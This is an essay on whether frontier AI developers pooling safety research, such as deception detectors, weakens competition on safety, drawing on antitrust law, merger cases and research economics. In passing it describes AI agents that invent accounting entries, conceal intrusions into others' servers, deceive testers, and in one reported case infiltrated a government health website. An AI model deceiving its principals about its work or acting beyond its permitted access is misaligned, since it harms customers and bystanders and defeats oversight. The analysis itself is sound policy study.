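# Whether pooling safety research reduces competition on safety quality

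## Pooled safety research and safety as something firms compete on

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for customers, but in the past few years they have also begun to work together on safety. Pooling safety research means sharing safety results, testing each other's models, or jointly funding or running research. This can spread good methods and avoid duplicated work, but it can also remove a reason for any one developer to be safer than the rest.

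Suppose three developers are each studying how to detect deception, using a model's outputs or internal workings to tell when it is giving a false account of what it has done. Each has its own team, method and models to test the method on. If they agree to work together, none of them has to spend a year on an approach that another has already found useless. They can also test a detector that works on one firm's models on the other two firms' models, and if it holds up, all three can use it right away.

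The loss is harder to see because it consists of things that no longer happen. When the firms worked separately, each had a reason to find a better detector first, because it could then tell a bank or a hospital that its agents were the ones whose reports the customer could trust. That reason weakens if all three firms receive every improvement at the same time. The joint team may also settle on one method where there used to be three. The size of the loss depends on whether the firms were already competing on safety, and on which kind of safety.

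### Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

Safety quality is how safe a developer's models and practices are, treated as a feature on which firms can compete, as they do on price. A firm's safety level is the amount of safety it chooses to deliver. Firms with the same knowledge can deliver different levels. For example, two firms may have the same deception detector, but one runs it before every release while the other runs it only when there is time.

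Some failures hurt the buyer, as when a company sets an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) to reconcile its accounts and the agent invents the missing entries. Other failures hurt people who never bought anything, as when a criminal uses a model to break into another company's network. This second kind of harm can also happen without a criminal. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the official review that followed when an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website. The public body harmed had no part in whatever task the agent was doing.

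Competition for customers gives a developer a direct reason to prevent harm to buyers, because a harmed buyer can switch to a rival. Third parties have no purchases to withdraw, so competition rewards a developer for preventing harm to them only indirectly, for example through lawsuits, regulators, or customers who don't want to be associated with the harm.

Even harm to buyers gives a developer a reason to improve safety only if the buyers can see it. Microsoft (2026), announcing a transparency initiative with more than 40 other organisations, stated that businesses often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request to an AI system and the outcome. Microsoft sells security tools and so has a commercial interest in making this claim, but if it is even roughly right, buyers must partly take the safety of what they pay for on trust.

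Opinions differ on how far commercial pressure encourages AI companies to prevent harm. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, call responsible development an "essential competitive parameter" for AI companies and point to the damage the Cambridge Analytica scandal did to Facebook. Much of the harm in that case fell on Facebook's own users, so it is better evidence about commercial pressure to protect users than about pressure to protect bystanders. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that safe AI may bring some profit if the market or the fear of regulation demands it, but expects the race between developers to distort that calculation.

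The same safety research can reduce both harm to customers and harm to outsiders. A deception detector, for example, may catch an agent that invents accounting entries as well as one that conceals an intrusion into someone else's server. A joint project to develop such a detector can therefore weaken effective competition on reliability while providing protection for outsiders, which that competition barely produced.

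### Forms of pooling, from publication to a common safety level

Publication is the loosest form of pooling. A developer that publishes a new attack on its own model shares the finding with everyone and asks for nothing in return. Some coordination still helps. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its own safeguards), the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other firms. The Forum is an industry non-profit that began work in July 2023, and Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

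Private sharing of results and incidents comes next, and the Forum runs the main example. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement that, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning people who try to gain access to models or manipulate them, and the methods they use;
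- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The agreement is mainly for exchanging warnings. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members, and its purpose is to manage risks to national security and public safety. A deception detector doesn't fit easily under any of the three headings, though an incident in which a model deceived its testers might fit under the first or third.

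The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared information under all three headings, including repositories of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". It gives no figures for what each firm contributed and names no model that became safer as a result, so outsiders have to rely on the Forum's word that the sharing helped. Felstead had already noted that few details of the mechanism were public.

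Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. The tester then sees how a rival's model behaves, whereas private sharing would give it only the rival's account. Joint funding requires less work from the firms' own teams. Through the Forum, members support an AI Safety Fund that pays for independent research, and each firm can continue its own programme.

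Joint research, the arrangement in the deception case, is harder to find among AI developers. The closest example in the Forum's own account is a set of resources it built from what members had shared, including evaluation datasets and documents on emerging practice for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both innocent and dangerous uses. Felstead proposes that rival developers go further and build models together for use in safety evaluation, but describes the idea only in general terms.

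Common standards extend cooperation from what firms know towards what they do. In the mild version, firms share a vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), for example, describes a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations and a three-tier scheme for deciding who should see the results. A stronger version is the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, whose signatories agreed to develop common technical standards and adhere to them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten AI companies among the signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that Google and Meta had not signed.

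In the tightest form of cooperation, rivals agree on how much safety each will deliver. The closest current case involves a government. The White House announced in December 2026 that companies which had signed its AI accord, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. A minimum leaves firms free to do more, and nothing in the accord as CNA describes it amounts to an agreement not to.

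### The talks of September 2026

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters in Washington that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit reported that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver, a point then in dispute in Washington. Asianet Newsable reported that the talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not jointly slowing development. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* noted that the three firms had not published a joint text on scope, duration or aims, or announced whether they would exchange test results.

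The work that has emerged since looks more like standard-setting than joint research. OpenAI described it as an effort to create a standards body, an idea that began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports an early objection from Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who writes the rules, and Cohere later signed the Paris call.

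By late September the body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its planners hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that its standards would cover how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors become certified. Its enforcement powers were still unspecified. All of this comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. A fuller summary of that reporting, by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself and did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments.

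So a single institution could combine several of these forms. Incident reports are shared information, and certifying auditors sets a common standard. If the institution ever set a pass mark for release, that would come close to fixing the safety level.

### The law on agreements between rivals

The governing US law is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business contract, but courts have long limited it to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without weighing their benefits. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains that this treatment applies where the agreement is "naked", with no legitimate joint project behind it.

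Courts judge nearly everything else under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to it. The challenger first shows a substantial harm. The firms then put forward a benefit, and the challenger can answer that they could have achieved it while restricting competition less. Protection for bystanders fits awkwardly into this test because fewer cyberattacks on outsiders, though plainly good, are not obviously a benefit to competition.

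Joint projects often come with side terms, which courts assess separately. A restraint counts as "ancillary", and so escapes per se treatment, if it is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. Suppose the three developers promise not to publish each other's unpatched vulnerabilities, and also promise not to study deception on their own. The joint work would hardly be possible without the first promise, but the second would be much harder to defend as ancillary. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* summarises the views of attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia, who want federal guidance to specify that a restraint does not qualify merely because it accompanies a lawful project. They were writing because there is currently no federal guidance on collaboration between competitors.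 The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

European Union law weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits in two stages. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition. Article 101(3) then exempts an agreement that brings progress and gives consumers a fair share of it, provided that the restrictions are indispensable and some real competition remains. Hua and Belfield stress that the rule can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and that fines run up to 10% of worldwide turnover. An infringement does not require a signed contract. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission, discussing pricing algorithms,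 took the position that concerted practices or an exchange of information can be enough.

Companies notify the competition authority of large mergers in advance, and it has to predict whether customers will be worse off once the parties stop competing altogether. Rivals that collaborate still compete for customers, and they usually judge for themselves whether the project is legal, at the risk of a later challenge. They can also ask the Department of Justice for its view beforehand, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests for AI companies. The distinction between mergers and collaborations can blur. Under the withdrawn guidelines, the agencies treated a collaboration as a merger only if, among other conditions, it ended all competition between the parties in the relevant market, a test the attorneys general criticised. Evidence about mergers applies only partly to pooling,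 because three developers that share a deception project still compete on price, capability and any safety work they keep to themselves.

### Compared with what the firms would have done separately

The effect of pooling, good or bad, is the difference between what happens under the agreement and what the same firms would have done without it. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the old US guidelines applied this test to benefits, which they described as goods that are better, cheaper or sooner to market than would be possible "absent the collaboration". The test also applies to harms. If two of the three developers were about to close their deception teams anyway, the agreement did not cause the loss of competition in deception research.

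In a hypothetical example, three developers pursue separate lines of research, each with an independent 30% chance of producing a working detector within a year. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

| Arrangement | Chance that all three have a detector | Chance that none has | Average number of firms with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, each keeps its result | 3% | 34% | 0.9 |
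| Separate, any success is published | 66% | 34% | 2.0 |
| Pooled, all three lines continue | 66% | 34% | 2.0 |
| Pooled, only one line continues | 30% | 70% | 0.9 |

If firms would otherwise keep their results secret, pooling that keeps all three lines of research going more than doubles the average number of firms with a detector. If they would have published anyway, the same agreement adds nothing. Pooling that cuts the work to a single line leaves the average the same as under secrecy and doubles the chance that no firm has a detector. The table also holds each line's 30% chance of success fixed, although sharing partial results might raise it and a weaker incentive to win might lower it.

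Once an agreement is running, nobody can observe what the firms would have done without it. The usual substitutes are what the firms did before they signed and what similar firms outside the agreement do now. The Frontier Model Forum already leaves few outside firms to compare, since its members include most of the leading American developers, and there will be fewer if it extends its information sharing to other frontier AI companies as planned.

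## The view that pooling weakens rivalry in safety research

The most developed argument against pooling comes from antitrust law. Competition authorities usually ask whether a deal will raise prices in an existing market, but that question is little help when the product, such as a deception detector, doesn't exist yet. To address this, American officials began in the early 1990s to treat research itself as something firms compete in. They used the idea mainly against mergers, but they also explained how it would apply to joint research between rivals, with an example that resembles three AI developers combining their teams working on deception detection.

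### Research as a market

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (1995) define an innovation market as research "directed to particular new or improved goods or processes" and its close substitutes. To find the substitutes, officials imagine that one owner controls all the research and ask what would stop that owner from slowing it down. A rival laboratory that could overtake the owner would count, as would an existing product good enough to compete with the one under development.

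The agencies restricted the concept of an innovation market to research that depends on specialised assets, or on characteristics that only certain firms have. In one of their hypothetical cases, only firms able to work with very strong materials could develop a component for aircraft turbines. If many firms have the ability and incentive to do the research, the agencies conclude that the market is competitive. If they can't tell which firms have that ability and incentive, they don't define an innovation market.

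The guidelines also contain a safety zone for agreements that the agencies would not normally challenge. The usual test is that the parties hold no more than 20% of any market the agreement significantly affects. Research often has no sales from which to calculate a share, so a research agreement can instead qualify if at least four independently controlled entities outside it have the assets and the incentive to do closely substitutable research. A joint venture counted as one effort alongside four others is a fifth of the total, which matches the 20% rule. An agreement to fix prices gets no protection however many rivals remain. The agencies also said that falling outside the zone does not by itself make an agreement anticompetitive, and they thought the great majority of licences outside it were probably lawful.

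In their example of joint research, three of the largest producers of a plastic for disposable bottles plan to develop a rapidly biodegradable version together, and only they will have the right to use the results. The market is research into biodegradable and other environmentally friendly containers. Officials would look for every other firm with the ability and incentive to do comparable research, including firms that don't compete with the three today. If there are at least four such firms, the venture is ordinarily unlikely to harm competition in research. If there are fewer, officials would ask whether the venture gives the partners the incentive and ability to cut their combined investment, or to slow or narrow the work. If that risk is significant, officials would consider benefits such as a better chance of success, an earlier result or lower costs.

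Much of the benefit of a biodegradable bottle goes to people who never bought it, and the same is true of an AI agent that doesn't break into other people's servers. The agencies still thought a loss of rivalry could harm research into the bottle.

The guidelines deal separately with pools, whose members license technology to each other. If members have to hand over future discoveries at little cost, each can wait for the others to do the work. The agencies expected this to cause problems only when a pool covers a large fraction of the potential research in an innovation market. When Gilbert (1995) announced the guidelines as a Justice Department official, in the speech *The 1995 Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property*, he gave the same warning about agreements to exchange licences for future technology. Two developers out of ten could therefore share all their discoveries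 without much risk to the field, but a pool of nearly all the leading developers would meet the agencies' condition.

### General Motors, ZF and the procedure for mergers

The Justice Department had already used the idea in a lawsuit. In 1992 General Motors announced that it would sell its Allison Transmission Division to the German company ZF Friedrichshafen. According to Rapp's *The Misapplication Of The Innovation Market Approach To Merger Analysis*, the two businesses were the world's largest makers of medium and heavy automatic transmissions. The government sued in November 1993, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the combined company would control 78% of the American market for transit bus transmissions. The government also alleged that the deal would reduce technological innovation.

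At a hearing in October 1995, Gilbert explained why the price argument was not enough (Federal Trade Commission, 1995). General Motors and ZF competed mainly in Europe. In most American markets, General Motors had no rival, and ZF was unlikely to become one. But competition in Europe pushed both companies to develop better transmissions, which American buyers could also buy. A merger could therefore leave those buyers with older technology, even in markets where it removed no competitor. The department had no power over the European product markets, and the companies might have resolved the small American overlaps by selling a few assets.

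The specialised assets in this case were the two companies' factories. Rapp notes that the complaint described them as the only places where anyone could test new designs. No court ruled on the argument, because General Motors abandoned the $525 million sale two days after the government sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Sell GM Division to Germans Dropped* (1993).

Gilbert and his colleague Steven Sunshine turned this reasoning into a general procedure in a 1995 article. Rapp summarises its five steps:

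1. Identify the research in which the merging firms overlap.
2. Find the other firms that do substitute research or could start soon.
3. Check whether competition in the final product would make it costly for the merged firm to cut research.
4. Measure how concentrated the research would become, and how that would affect investment.
5. Consider efficiencies, such as an end to duplicated work.

Christine Varney, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Why Innovation Market Analysis Makes Sense* (Varney 1995) that innovation market analysis required only a refinement of traditional antitrust tools. The commission had already moved towards this approach in 1990, when it opposed the drug company Roche's purchase of a controlling stake in Genentech. Both companies were researching the same type of AIDS treatment, and neither had an approved product. After 1995 the approach spread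 through the commission's merger work (Rapp 2004).

In January 2017 the agencies reissued the guidelines and replaced the term "innovation market" with "research and development markets", as Clifford Chance's *The U.S. DOJ and FTC Issue Two Updated Antitrust Guidelines* (2017) reports. ICLE's *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (2016) had argued that antitrust enforcement should not focus on such markets at all. The Global Antitrust Institute had asked the agencies to limit the use of these markets, but Mondaq reports that the agencies did not adopt the suggestion.

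### The Dow and DuPont decision

The European Commission took the theory further when two American chemical companies, Dow and DuPont, proposed to merge. It opened an in-depth investigation in August 2016 and, according to its *Final Report in Case M.7932*, raised formal objections about innovation competition in December. The Commission approved the merger on 27 March 2017 on condition that DuPont sell major parts of its pesticide business (European Commission, 2017).

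The Commission began by counting the companies that could take a pesticide all the way from discovery to worldwide sale, and found five. Chemistry World's *To satisfy competition concerns, DuPont will swap crop protection R&D assets* names the other three as BASF, Bayer and Syngenta. Smaller companies might sell pesticides or work on one stage, but the Commission treated the ability to carry out every stage as the scarce asset.

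The Commission then looked inside the industry at what it called innovation spaces, which are areas of research with a common target, such as controlling a group of insects on a group of crops. Within each space it compared the companies' early pipeline products and their lines of research, meaning the scientists, patents and equipment that each devoted to the target. Where Dow and DuPont were both pursuing a target, the merged firm could drop one effort. In a passage of the decision that Petit (2018) quotes, the Commission found that the merger threatened innovation both in these overlapping spaces and in crop protection overall.

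The Commission's more ambitious claim was about crop protection overall. It predicted that the merged company would spend less on research than the two would have separately, so fewer new pesticides would reach farmers in later years. It did not need to identify each product that would be lost. It relied partly on internal documents, including the companies' plans for research after the merger, and partly on patent data, giving more weight to patents that later inventors had often cited. The documents bear directly on what the managers intended. The patents are weaker evidence because they show who had been good at research but not what the merged company would cut.

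To preserve the rivalry, the Commission required DuPont to sell its global research organisation along with the products. *Understanding the new frontier for merger control and innovation* (Forbes, Hughes and Sangha, 2018) describes this as the first time the Commission had required one party to divest its global research and development. The buyer was FMC, another American chemical company (European Commission, *Commission conditionally clears FMC’s acquisition of parts of DuPont’s crop protection business*, 2017). According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *What’s new in innovation?*, the US Justice Department did not think concerns about innovation justified the European remedy.

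Safer pesticides were among the innovations at stake in the merger between Dow and DuPont. In its announcement, reprinted in AAFarmer's *Commission clears merger between Dow and DuPont, subject to conditions*, the Commission referred to protecting innovation for "safer and better products in the future" and counted lower toxicity among the improvements. The case is therefore an example of an authority treating safety as something that research rivals produce. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because a pesticide maker needs a regulator's approval before selling a product. Part of the pressure to reduce toxicity comes from regulators and would remain after a merger.

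### Why one owner might do less research than two

Critics asked for the economic reasoning behind the industry-wide prediction. *An innovative leap into the theoretical abyss*, a 2017 brief by the economics consultancy RBB, called the theory broader and more speculative than the concerns in earlier mergers. It responded in part to a paper by Federico, Langus and Valletti, the last of whom was the Commission's chief economist. Their explanation centres on business stealing, the sales a firm gains from a rival by improving its own product. A firm ignores its rival's lost sales when it decides how much to spend on research. A company that owns both laboratories takes into account that a success in one reduces the value of a success in the other.

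To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose two firms are each trying to develop a deception detector. A firm that succeeds alone earns $100 million, but if both succeed, competition reduces the reward to $30 million each. A probability x of success costs a firm $65 million × x², so each further increase in x costs more than the last.

For an independent firm, success is worth 100(1 − x) + 30x on average, because its rival also succeeds with chance x. The firm spends until that value equals the marginal cost of raising its chance of success, which is 130x. Solving 100 − 70x = 130x gives each firm a 50% chance of success. If one company owns both laboratories and both succeed, the second detector adds nothing to its income, so success in either laboratory is worth only 100(1 − x). Solving 100 − 100x = 130x gives each laboratory about a 43% chance.

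| Ownership | Chance of success in each open laboratory | Chance of at least one detector |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival firms | 50% | 75% |
| One owner, both laboratories open | 43% | 68% |
| One owner, one laboratory closed | 77% | 77% |

For the last row, suppose that keeping a laboratory open costs another $10 million, whatever it achieves. Both rivals would still find the research worthwhile. A single owner would close one laboratory and spend more on the other, to avoid paying for two successes when it can use only one. The chance of getting a detector is then slightly higher than under competition.

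Denicolò and Polo made a more general version of this reply to Federico, Langus and Valletti, whose result depends on the merged firm keeping both laboratories at work. Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili made a different objection, that a merged firm may earn a higher margin on each sale. This makes it more valuable to attract customers with a better product, which can offset the lost incentive to steal business from a rival. Marshall and Parra (2016) had already built a model in which less competition could increase both research and consumers' long-run welfare.

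So theory gives a reason to worry about losing a rival but no general rule. In AI safety, much depends on whether a second team would mostly repeat the first team's work. Closing one effort may do little harm if both developers are training the same kind of detector on the same kind of data. But if one examines a model's internal workings while the other examines its behaviour, the second approach may succeed even if the first fails.

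### The objections of 1995 and the Genzyme case

The American version of the theory had faced similar criticism from the start. Dennis Carlton, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the October 1995 hearing that the theory required three claims: that lower spending on research is harmful, that fewer competing researchers lead to less research and fewer products, and that too few other firms are available to fill the gap. He thought none was generally true. Carlton disclosed that he had consulted for General Motors and ZF. According to the Federal Trade Commission transcript, he also said he knew of no new automatic transmission from ZF in the two years since the government stopped the sale, though two years is a short time in which to judge research on heavy machinery.

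Rapp concentrated on the first two links. He argued that research spending is an input, and that more of it does not reliably produce more innovation. One of his examples was General Motors, which spent $67.2 billion on research and investment beyond depreciation during the 1980s, yet its shares were worth $26.2 billion at the end of that period. He also argued that even if an authority could predict that a merger would reduce research, it would have no principled way to tell a harmful cut from the sensible closure of a failing or duplicated project. He cited a survey by the economist F. M. Scherer, who found no important general effect of market concentration on innovation.

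Gilbert conceded much of this at the hearing, where he called the empirical support "very, very weak". He still thought the concept useful in unusual cases if officials investigated the facts closely. His simplest theoretical argument was that a dominant firm gains less from inventing a better product than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces sales the firm already had.

The same disagreement later arose over Genzyme's 2001 purchase of Novazyme. Both companies were working on treatments for Pompe disease, a rare inherited muscle disorder. No other company was close to a treatment, so the merger left a single research effort in control of the field. The Federal Trade Commission investigated after the deal and closed the case in January 2004 without taking action. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, argued that neither economic theory nor the evidence justified presuming that such a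 merger harms innovation, and that combining the programmes might speed up a treatment. One commissioner, Mozelle Thompson, dissented.

Sunshine himself seems to have doubted how much such cases could prove. A month after the closure, Sunshine and Lave (2004), in *Innovation Markets Analysis*, asked whether Genzyme was an example of insufficient evidence of an effect, and suggested that the tool might rarely be of practical use. In a later essay, Gilbert recommended that the agencies be more specific about their innovation concerns when they challenge a merger. For AI safety, that would mean naming the research a pool was likely to end, rather than claiming in general that fewer teams produce less safety.

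The Genzyme case also shows how a loss of parallel research can come with a gain. Patients with a fatal disease benefit from the earliest effective treatment, whichever laboratory produces it. Similarly, the potential victims of an AI failure have no reason to want two teams if a combined team would prevent the failure sooner.

### Counting the independent efforts in AI safety

To apply the theory to AI, an authority would first have to choose a line of research. "AI safety" is too broad, because someone who can block requests for help with biological weapons may not be able to detect deception. If three developers pool their deception research, the relevant efforts are those to detect deception by capable models. Work on other dangers would count only if it could be quickly redirected to detecting deception.

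The next requirement is a specialised asset. ICLE argued that nobody could monopolise research because capital, researchers, software and hardware are openly available on the world market. That is only partly true of safety research. Researchers can change employers, and anyone with enough money can rent computing power, although experiments on the largest models may cost more than a university can pay. But a developer can refuse to let outsiders examine its frontier model's internal workings or training records, however much they offer. Such a model resembles the factories in the transmission case, because some experiments can't be done anywhere else.

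Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, weaken this barrier. A university group can study deception in such a model without asking the leading American developers. Its results would be a close substitute for research on closed models if they carried over, but they would be less useful if deception in the newest systems took forms that the open models didn't show.

The count therefore depends on the definition. The table starts from the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The outsiders are examples, and an authority would have to check that each had the staff and the incentive to study deception.

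| Members of the pool | Research that counts as a substitute | Independent efforts left outside | Meets the 1995 threshold of four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Work by large American model developers | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | Just, if all four are independent |
| All six Forum members | Work by large American model developers | xAI | No |
| All six Forum members | Work by model developers anywhere | xAI, Alibaba, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and others | Only if at least four do comparable research |
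| All six Forum members | Any serious work, including on open-weight models | The developers above, plus universities, non-profits and government institutes | Yes |

The three-firm pool only just meets the threshold, and ownership ties could put it below. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an AI Central newsletter article, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic. Minority stakes don't necessarily give control, but they give each company a financial interest in a pool member. If an authority decided that Microsoft and Amazon were not independent for this purpose, only Meta and xAI would remain.

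The theory is strongest under the narrow definition if all six Forum members join one programme, because only one effort would remain outside, well short of four. If universities and government institutes also count, the pool comfortably meets the threshold. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much safety research needs access to the newest closed models. Ordinary paid access may be enough to test a model's behaviour, but outsiders depend much more on the developer when they study internal mechanisms or how deception develops during training.

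Falling short of four would not make a joint programme illegal. Under the approach in the bottle example, officials would next ask whether the members had an incentive and the ability to slow the work together. One possible incentive is saving money. Another, which Gilbert described at the 1995 hearing, is the fear that regulators would require a new technology once it was proven, making the companies' existing assets obsolete. He said that such ventures would be very unusual, but cited the American carmakers' joint work on pollution controls as a case where the government had alleged this motive.

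AI developers could face the same temptation. Suppose a reliable deception detector showed that a profitable model sometimes conceals its actions. Customers might demand refunds, and governments might block the model's release until its developer fixed the problem. A developer working alone might still publish the detector if its own model did well and its rivals' models did badly. If all the developers ran the research together, none could gain that advantage, and all might prefer to spend another year refining the method. This form of the argument is the most serious for people outside the market, because they would bear much of the harm during the delay.

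The defence would point out that each member brings models and training records the others lack, and that a method that works on every member's models is more convincing than one that works on a single developer's. Rapp notes that the government recognised in its earlier guidelines, issued in 1988, that some research might succeed only if most or even all of the capable firms cooperated. An authority that accepted this about deception research could approve a pool even if it left no independent rival.

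### How joint research differs from a merger

Dow and DuPont planned to stop competing altogether, whereas members of a joint safety programme would go on selling rival models. Their continued rivalry limits the programme's power over research. The owner of two laboratories can close one, but a joint programme controls only the money and staff that its members give it, and a member that thinks the programme is moving too slowly can restart its own team. Whether a member is free to do so depends partly on the side terms of the agreement. A promise not to do separate research on deception would give the programme much of the power over research that a merged firm would have. Members that promise only to share certain results could still restart their own research, although a developer that has dismissed its team may need a year or more to rebuild it.

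The merger comparison may understate the danger in one respect. A merged firm keeps the profit from a successful detector, which was $100 million in the example above. Two firms that share a detector and still compete would earn $30 million each, or $60 million together, so they have less reason to pay for the research unless sharing findings makes it much cheaper.

Rapp and Carlton thought firms would find it hard to collude to cut research. Research is secret, so a firm could agree to go slowly and then race ahead without its rivals knowing. A safety pool may remove some of this protection against collusion. Members that exchange results and attend the same meetings learn how much work the others are doing and can see whether anyone is trying to get ahead. They would learn much less about each other's work if the pool shared only finished results, or only warnings about dangerous weaknesses.

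Rapp used joint ventures to argue against the whole theory. If concentrated research gives firms the incentive and ability to restrict it, he wrote, then a research joint venture in such a market is "a cartel, pure and simple", yet Congress and the agencies encouraged such ventures. Work by the economists Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig, which Rapp also describes, partly resolves this contradiction. They supported favourable treatment for joint research on the condition that the main competition in the research came from firms outside the venture. A pool of two small developers would easily meet that condition, but a pool of all six Forum members would meet it only if outside researchers could keep up.

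The theory does not appear to have been used in a legal case about AI safety yet. The newsletter AI Central says official encouragement of the laboratories' shared safety work rests on an "untested legal assumption". It also mentions an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, which argued that Project Glasswing could break section 1 of the Sherman Act. Project Glasswing is an Anthropic consortium that searches critical infrastructure for security weaknesses. Only members can use a powerful Anthropic model called Mythos Preview, so the issue there includes the exclusion of rivals as well as the effect on research among members.

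New American guidance could settle how much of this reasoning still applies. ICLE proposed in May 2026 that the agencies protect research collaborations up to a 25% market share, according to AI Central. A pool of the leading American developers would probably exceed that limit if the agencies measured sales of frontier models, but it might not if they measured safety research and included universities and public institutes.

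## The view that pooling makes every developer safer

Supporters of pooling argue that a developer can share a safety finding and still use it. For example, a developer that learns how to catch a model lying about its work can give the method to a rival. It may lose an advantage with customers, but the rival's model becomes safer, and so do the people that model might have harmed. Supporters think this gain usually outweighs the loss of competition. They also doubt that the competition was doing much for safety, because it tends to reward whoever releases a model first.

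### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) compares AI safety to a stable climate and disease control. A company pays for its own safety measures, but much of the benefit goes to others. Each company may therefore wait for somebody else to pay, which economists call free riding, and the total effort ends up too small.

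Suppose a deception detector would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of six developers $20 million in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. No developer would spend $50 million to save $20 million, but together the six would save $120 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $8.3 million to save $20 million. These figures leave out the benefit to people whose servers a deceptive agent would otherwise have broken into.

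The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the general explanation in a 1962 essay, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Research is risky, and firms can't fully insure themselves against failure. It produces information, which is expensive to discover but cheap to pass on. The inventor also has trouble selling it, because buyers can't judge its worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Firms therefore invest too little in research. Secrecy or a patent raises the inventor's income but keeps the idea from firms that could have used it at almost no cost.

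Both sides of the dispute over pooling can cite Arrow's essay. It also contains a version of the argument Gilbert made at the 1995 hearing, that a dominant firm gains less from an invention than a newcomer would. Arrow's remedy for underfunding was to have governments, or other bodies that don't judge research by profit and loss, finance it.

Joint research by rivals is a private alternative. Abbott (2026) recommends it in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, a reply to the US agencies' request for comments. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that firms working together can capture some of the gains that each would lose on its own, and that they might build testing environments and evaluation tools that no single firm would find worth the money. He presents this as straightforward economics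 and doesn't estimate how many such tools are missing.

A pool solves the problem only if its members contribute. In the example above, a developer that joined and paid nothing would still save $20 million. Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, so a member can receive more than it shares.

### Measuring what research is worth to others

How badly firms underfund research depends on how much of its value goes to others. That share is hard to measure because one firm's research can help other firms that learn from it (a spillover) but can also take sales from them (business stealing). A study that doesn't separate the two effects could underestimate the spillover.

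In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these effects using data on American firms. They treated two firms as close in technology if they patented the same kinds of things, and as close in the market if they sold in the same industries. A camera maker and a medical scanner maker might share a technology but no customers, so they could learn from each other's research without losing sales to each other.

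The basic measure of technological closeness compares the firms' patents. If Tᵢ lists the share of firm i's patents in each technology class, then

closeness of i and j = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) ÷ (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

The result is 1 for firms with the same mix of patents and 0 for firms with no patent class in common. For example, if firm A holds half its patents in sensors and half in software, and firm B holds all of its patents in software, their closeness is about 0.71. If B has built up a research stock of $100 million, it adds $71 million to the knowledge A can learn from. A's total exposure to spillovers is the sum of these contributions from all other firms. The same calculation with sales in place of patents gives A's exposure to competitors' research.

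Bloom and his co-authors used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the causal effect of research spending, because these incentives alter spending without directly changing what there is to discover. They found that spillovers were larger than business stealing, and that the gross return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

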